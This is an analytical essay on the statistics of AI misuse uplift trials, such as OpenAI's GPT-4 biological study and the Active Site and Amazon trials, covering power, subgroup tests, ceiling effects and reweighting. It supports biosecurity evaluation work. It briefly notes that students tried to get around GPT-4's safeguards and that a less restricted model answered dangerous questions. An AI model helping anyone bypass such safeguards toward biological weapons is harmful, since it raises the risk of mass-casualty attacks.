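OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 was an early misuse trial that tested experts and students side by side. OpenAI randomized the 50 experts and 50 students separately, so 25 experts and 25 students had GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Participants worked alone on five written tasks, in random order, covering ideation, acquisition, magnification (producing more of the agent), formulation and release.

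Specialists at the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. They scored accuracy, completeness and innovation, each from 1 to 10. Accuracy meant including all the key steps, and completeness meant including the details someone would need to carry them out. Participants had five hours, but half finished in about three, and only two of the 100 ran out of time.

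| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in accuracy | 0.88 points | 0.25 points |
| Average gain in completeness | 0.82 points | 0.41 points |
| Model in the AI arm | A research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly | The standard GPT-4, which could refuse |
| Conversations containing a refusal, by text search | 3 (about 1%) | 30 (about 10%) |
| Use of AI models outside the study | Very few used them daily | About half used them daily |

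The model had no clear effect on innovation, speed or how difficult participants found the tasks. Neither gain in accuracy was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when researchers run many tests. If the correction covered every combination of five measures, five tasks and two tiers, the threshold fell from 0.05 to 0.001. With 25 people in each arm, a difference would then have to reach about 0.9 standard deviations to be significant.

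OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to the study that a single test of total accuracy, with no correction, would have been significant. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticized the correction and argued that a gain of 0.88 points is sizeable. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes the correction as the core of the public criticism. The critics have a point because, as OpenAI itself noted, missing a real danger may do more harm than a false alarm. But their dispute is about whether GPT-4 helped at all. Even if the experts' gain is significant and the students' gain is not, this doesn't show that the two gains differ.

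To establish that, researchers have to test the gap itself, which is 0.63 points. If participants' average accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.5 points within each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −0.6 to 1.8 points. The gap would be statistically significant only if that standard deviation were about 0.8 points or less.

Even a clear gap would have been hard to interpret, because the tiers differed in more than skill. The experts' version of GPT-4 refused less often and, in a small sample of conversations, wrote longer lists and gave more statistics, which could have raised completeness scores. Some students spent a lot of time trying to get around the standard model's safeguards. But the students had more practice with AI models, which could have helped them.

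The effect of the refusals is uncertain. When OpenAI used GPT-4 instead of a text search to look for refusals and technical errors, it found 28 affected responses among students and 17 among experts, a much smaller difference than with the text search.

OpenAI kept the research version from students for security reasons, but it could have given the standard version to half of the experts in the AI arm. Comparing those experts with the students would have held the model constant, although only about a dozen experts would have used each version.

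On magnification and formulation, students with GPT-4 scored about as well as experts without it. Zhang and colleagues similarly compared novices who had AI models with experts who had only the internet. These comparisons show how well less skilled people can do with a model. They don't measure how much experts would gain from the same model, and experts who had it might have scored higher still.

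### Active Site's subgroup tests

Hong and colleagues used the cell culture results to look for differences in uplift within a single tier, their novices. For each trait, they fitted one model in which AI access multiplied everyone's odds of success by the same amount, and another in which the multiplier could vary with the trait. They then used a likelihood ratio test to check whether the second model fitted the data better than chance would explain.

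| Trait | Change in the odds ratio for AI access, per standard deviation | 95% confidence interval | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior biology experience | × 0.68 | 0.34 to 1.36 | 0.27 |
| Prior experience with AI models | × 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.16 | 0.12 |
| Nonverbal reasoning | × 0.94 | 0.39 to 2.27 | 0.90 |

None of these results is a clear interaction, but they don't show that everyone gained equally either. Across all participants, AI access multiplied the odds of success in cell culture by about 1.8. Take that as the odds ratio for someone with an average score on the biology survey, which was just under 5 out of 30. A person one standard deviation below the average would score about zero, and a person one standard deviation above it would score about 9. The published interval implies very different possibilities for these two people:

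| Value for biology experience | Odds ratio for AI access at a score near 0 | Odds ratio for AI access at a score near 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate (0.68) | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Lower limit (0.34) | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Upper limit (1.36) | 1.3 | 2.4 |

At the lower limit of the estimate, AI access greatly helps complete beginners and hinders people with a little experience, while at the upper limit, people with some experience gain more than beginners do. A trial that can't rule out either possibility hasn't shown that experience is irrelevant.

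Each additional standard deviation of biology experience was associated with 1.21 times the odds of success in the control arm and 0.82 times the odds in the AI arm, but both intervals include no relationship. Prior AI experience shows the same pattern (1.35 and 0.78). It would be strange if familiarity with AI models helped only the people who couldn't use them, so chance is a plausible explanation for both patterns. If the biology pattern is real, the models might be replacing what a little experience provides, which future trials could test.

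Even a precise finding of no interaction among these novices would reveal little about biology graduates or professional virologists.

### Why gaps between tiers are hard to detect

A trial large enough to detect uplift is usually far too small to detect a difference in uplift between expertise tiers. Suppose the trial has two tiers of equal size. Each tier has half the participants, so the standard error of its uplift estimate is √2 times that of the overall estimate. The difference between the two tiers' estimates combines two independent errors, which multiplies the standard error by √2 again, making it twice that of the overall estimate.

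Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, halving one takes four times as many people. The table shows how many participants a two-arm trial needs for an 80% chance of a significant result, with a two-sided threshold of 0.05:

| What the trial should detect | Participants needed |
|---|---|
| An overall uplift of 0.4 standard deviations | About 200 |
| A gap of 0.4 standard deviations between two equal tiers | About 800 |
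| A gap of 0.2 standard deviations between two equal tiers | About 3,100 |

A gap between tiers as large as the overall uplift would be a big difference. If the overall uplift is 0.4, one tier gains 0.6 and the other 0.2, a threefold difference. Smaller gaps are more likely, and no misuse trial has come close to 3,100 participants.

Unequal tiers make the problem worse. If *p* is the share of participants in one tier, and scores vary equally in both:

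*standard error of the gap = standard error of the overall uplift ÷ √(p × (1 − p))*

Splitting the Active Site participants at a score of 10 on the biology survey puts 84% of them in the lower tier. With that split, the standard error of the difference in uplift between the two tiers would be about 2.7 times that of the overall uplift. Detecting a difference as large as the overall uplift would therefore take more than seven times as many participants as detecting the overall uplift itself.

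Romero-Severson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They want varied participants, because variety reveals more of the ways people and AI models interact, but they warn that a highly varied group needs a much larger sample, which may not be feasible. They want enough people of each kind to observe, so the problem remains even if researchers give up significance tests.

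Researchers are more likely to detect a difference in uplift between expertise levels if they recruit people with very different levels of skill. If uplift changes steadily with expertise, a trial that compares complete beginners with experienced laboratory workers will show a larger difference in uplift than one that compares beginners with second-year students. Researchers should also name one comparison in advance, because a trial that tests four unrelated traits at the 0.05 level has about a 19% chance of finding at least one false interaction. They could also combine data from several trials, provided the trials measured expertise in the same way.

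### Percentage points, ratios and risk

Even with unlimited data, the tier that gains more can depend on the scale. Consider these invented success rates:

| Tier | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 2% | 6% | 4 points | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Experts | 50% | 65% | 15 points | 1.3 | 1.9 |

Experts gain almost four times as many percentage points as novices, but novices' success rate triples while experts' rises by less than a third. Experts' success rate could not have tripled, because it started at 50%. Both comparisons are correct, but they are relevant to different questions about risk.

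| Question | Measure to use |
|---|---|
| How many more attempts would succeed? | The difference, multiplied by the number of people in the tier who try |
| How much more likely is a person in this tier to succeed than before? | The ratio |
| Can people in this tier now do the task? | The success rate with AI |

The number of people in each tier matters as much as how far AI access raises their success rate. If 1,000 novices and 20 experts attempted the task, AI access would add 40 successes among the novices and three among the experts. A company that looked only at the experts' 15-point gain would focus on the group that accounts for fewer of the added successes.

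The ratio is more useful than the difference when the trial covers one step of a longer process. Suppose a novice who completes the tested task has a 10% chance of completing everything else. AI access then raises the chance of finishing the whole process from 0.2% to 0.6%. The chance still triples, but the difference shrinks from 4 percentage points to 0.4. This calculation assumes that the model doesn't help with the other steps, and that people who needed its help with the tested task are as likely to complete the rest as those who didn't.

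Odds ratios are convenient in statistical models but don't directly answer any of these questions. Because the Active Site tests use odds ratios, they would correctly find no interaction if AI access multiplied everyone's odds of success by 1.8. Yet someone with a 10% chance of success would gain about 7 percentage points, while someone with a 50% chance would gain about 14.

Whether a result counts as dangerous can depend on the scale used to measure uplift. Gupta and colleagues treated an increase as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the measure's range, which is 10 percentage points for an estimated chance of success. In the biological part of the study, technical experts gave the plans written or revised with the model an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon. If the model had doubled this chance from 3.5%, the increase would still have been well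 below the threshold. A fixed threshold in percentage points is a reasonable guard against trivial effects, but it makes uplift hard to find among people who rarely succeed.

Researchers should report the success rates in both arms of every expertise tier, so that readers can calculate whichever measure of uplift they need. The claim that novices benefit most is strongest when it holds in percentage points, because novices who start lower and gain at least as many points as experts also gain more as a ratio.

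### Floor and ceiling effects in scores

A ceiling effect occurs when participants score so close to the maximum that a test can't measure further improvement. Suppose AI access improves everyone's performance by the equivalent of 2 points on a test with a maximum score of 10. Novices go from 3 to 5, but experts who start at 9 reach only 10, so their measured uplift is 1 point. The measured uplift is twice as large for novices even though the model helped both groups equally.

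A floor effect hides improvement at the low end of the scale. If a procedure has ten steps and the trial records only whether people finish, a novice who completes two steps without the model and would complete six with it fails either way. An expert who moves from nine steps to ten becomes a success. The trial therefore shows uplift for the expert and none for the novice, even though the model helps the novice complete more additional steps.

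In the 2024 study, OpenAI found very few accuracy scores of 9 or 10 except in ideation, so a ceiling effect is unlikely to have hidden much of the experts' gain on the other tasks. A floor effect among students is more plausible because anyone who missed an early step received no points for more advanced steps in the same section. A student might have used GPT-4 to get several later steps right and earned nothing for them. This scoring rule makes sense for judging whether a plan would work, but it can understate what a less skilled person learned from the model.

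The Active Site trial had only nine completions of the core sequence to compare, so Hong and colleagues learned more by giving partial credit for how far each person got. They analyzed progress through the separate steps and estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI access had a positive effect.

Ceiling effects can also make an AI tool appear to close the gap between experts and novices. *Empowering Clinical Trial Design through AI* (2025) studied *PowerGPT*, a tool from outside misuse research that helps users choose statistical tests and calculate sample sizes. The paper reports that PowerGPT improved accuracy for people with and without statistical training, and that those without training became about as accurate as trained statisticians. The tool may have made up for the missing training. But if the questions were easy enough for most people to answer with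 its help, trained statisticians might still have had an advantage on harder ones.

The model's own ability can also limit uplift. Suppose a model working alone would score 60% on a written test, and everyone with access copies its answers. Novices who would have scored 20% without it gain 40 points, experts who would have scored 50% gain 10, and specialists who would have scored 70% lose 10. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who had access to them, so those novices weren't just copying. Still, the example shows why uplift may shrink with expertise on tasks a model can do unaided. There is less reason to expect this in lab work, where a person has to carry out the answer.

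Before a trial begins, researchers should try its tasks on people from every tier, with and without AI. If many people get the lowest or highest possible score, the tasks need easier or harder parts. The final report should give the share of participants in each tier who got the lowest possible score and the share who got the highest.

### Does including experienced people inflate uplift?

Gupta and colleagues kept experienced people out of Amazon's trial partly because they expected existing ability to inflate the measured uplift.

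The uplift of a mixed group is the weighted average of the uplifts in its expertise tiers, so experienced participants affect the estimate through how much they gain from the model. Their existing ability doesn't inflate uplift by itself, because in a randomized trial it raises both arms' averages by the same expected amount.

Including experienced people therefore increases the average gain only if they gain more than novices do. In the following examples, novices make up 80% of participants and their scores rise from 20 to 30 out of 100, a gain of 10 points and a ratio of 1.5.

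| Experienced people's scores without and with AI | Uplift in the mixed group | Ratio in the mixed group | Effect on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 92 | 8.4 points | 1.25 | Diluted |
| 60 and 70 | 10 points | 1.36 | Unchanged |
| 50 and 70 | 12 points | 1.46 | Inflated |

Including experienced participants lowers the estimated uplift if they already score near the maximum and so have little room to improve (a ceiling effect), but raises it if they ask the model better questions and catch more of its errors. Uplift measured as a ratio falls in all three examples, even where uplift measured as a difference rises, because the experienced participants' ratio is below 1.5 each time.

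Published results don't settle which case is most realistic. In OpenAI's study, averaging the two tiers equally gives an accuracy uplift of about 0.57 points, more than twice the students' 0.25. This would support the claim if the experts hadn't used a less restricted model. In the Active Site trial, the best estimate for biology experience suggests dilution, but the interval also includes the opposite effect. Meta's hacking trial found no significant improvement among novices or experts.

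The claim is correct for a different part of Amazon's framework. Gupta and colleagues also tested whether plans made with the model were reliable enough to succeed, by comparing experts' estimates with the record of past plots. Of 89 biological plots in a database of real incidents, 23 led to someone using the agent, so they set the biological threshold for delivering a weapon at 26%. The equivalent radiological threshold was 7%. Plans made with the model scored 7% in the biological part and 23% in the radiological part. Each score is the lower of the technical and operational experts' averages.

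This test doesn't subtract the control group's results, so experienced participants would have raised the average even if the model had contributed nothing. Limiting expertise guards against this inflation, which the randomized comparison avoids by subtracting the control group's results.

The researchers also give a stronger reason for the limit, which is that safety frameworks mostly concern people whom a model would newly enable. An average that includes other participants doesn't describe those people, whether the others raise or lower it. Researchers could still recruit experienced people as a separate tier, which would let them test the claim about inflation without changing the result for novices.

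### Sorting people by their own scores

When everyone in a trial works first without AI and then with it, sorting participants by their first score distorts the estimated uplift. If researchers call the lower half novices and the upper half experts, then compare how much each half improved, the model will seem to help the weaker half more even when it helps everyone equally or not at all.

The cause is regression to the mean. A person's score depends partly on luck, such as which ideas came to mind or how strict the grader was. Low scorers were unlucky on average and tend to do better the second time without any help, while high scorers tend to do worse. If the two sessions have the same average and spread, and luck in one doesn't affect the other:

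*expected change without any uplift = (1 − reliability) × (average score − first score)*

Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 50, a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.6. Someone who first scored 40 would be expected to score 44 the next time, and someone who first scored 60 would be expected to score 56. Now suppose AI access adds exactly 5 points for everyone:

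| Half, by first score | Change from regression to the mean | True uplift | Apparent uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half | +3.2 points | 5 points | 8.2 points |
| Upper half | −3.2 points | 5 points | 1.8 points |

A reader would wrongly conclude that novices gained more than four times as much as experts. Recruiting more participants would not remove this false gap and would make it look more certain.

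The crossover group in Amazon's trial planned without the model and revised with it the next day. Defining these participants' skill by their first-day scores could create the same kind of false gap, though Gupta and colleagues didn't do this. The gap might be smaller than in the example, because a lucky idea in the original plan can survive into the revision. But graders' errors would still produce some regression to the mean, and the best plans would have less room to improve.

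Researchers can avoid the problem by sorting participants with a separate, earlier test and measuring improvement between two later scores, since luck on the earlier test doesn't affect the later ones. In a two-arm trial, they can sort both arms by the earlier test and compare final scores within each tier. Any regression to the mean then affects both arms equally and cancels out. Misclassifying participants can still shrink the measured difference in uplift between tiers, but it won't produce a difference where none exists.

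Sorting by final score creates a different problem, because access to a model can change who scores highest. Zhang and colleagues report the average score of the top half of performers in each group alongside the average for everyone, which is useful for seeing what the best performers achieved. But the difference between the top halves of the AI and control arms is not the uplift for skilled people. A mediocre participant who happens to prompt well might be in the AI arm's top half only because of the model.

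### Reweighting to a different mix of skill

The people who might misuse a model won't have the same mix of skill levels as the participants in a trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends describing each trial by its AI system, outcome, population and comparison, instead of calling it a "human uplift study". Naming the population helps readers see when a result needs adjusting before it is applied to a different population.

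If a trial reports uplift by tier, researchers can estimate the average uplift in a new population by multiplying each tier's uplift by that tier's share of the population and adding the results. If novices go from 2% to 6% and experts go from 50% to 65%, a trial with equal numbers of each would report an average uplift of 9.5 points. In a population with 5% experts, the uplift would be 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 15, or about 4.6 points.

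| Share of experts | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 4.0 points | 3.0 |
| 5% | 4.4% | 8.95% | 4.6 points | 2.0 |
| 20% | 11.6% | 17.8% | 6.2 points | 1.5 |
| 50% | 26.0% | 35.5% | 9.5 points | 1.4 |

Researchers have to reweight the success rates in each arm before they calculate a ratio. For a population with 5% experts, averaging the tiers' ratios would give a ratio of 2.9, although AI access only doubles that population's success rate.

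Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. If each tier's uplift has a standard error of 3 points, the average in the evenly split trial has a standard error of about 2.1 points. Reweighting to a population with 5% experts raises this to about 2.9 points, because the estimate then depends almost entirely on the novice half of the data.

The calculation assumes that novices in the trial gain as much from AI as novices in the new population would. The gains might differ if the trial's novices reason better or use AI models more skilfully than those in the new population, or if they have less time than a determined attacker would. Researchers can weight by several traits at once, but each added trait leaves fewer people in each group, and weighting can't correct for traits they didn't measure. The model, the task and the resources available without AI must also be comparable.

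Weighting a trial's results to match a new population works only if the trial included people from every expertise tier in that population. The Active Site trial included no experienced biologists, so weighting its results can't produce an estimate for a population that includes them. Researchers could extend the trend among novices, but they would be guessing that it continues with more expertise.

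Nobody knows the mix of skill among people who would attempt a biological or chemical attack, so reporting uplift for a range of mixes is more honest than reporting a single reweighted figure. In the example, a company could say that uplift lies between 4 and 6.2 points if experts make up no more than a fifth of attackers. This range does not account for chance error.

A model may also change how many people attempt the task. Suppose 100 novices would attempt it without AI and 2% would succeed, while 300 would attempt it with a model and 6% would succeed. The number of successes would rise ninefold, from two to 18. A trial that assigns people to attempt the task can measure the threefold increase in the success rate but not the increase in attempts.
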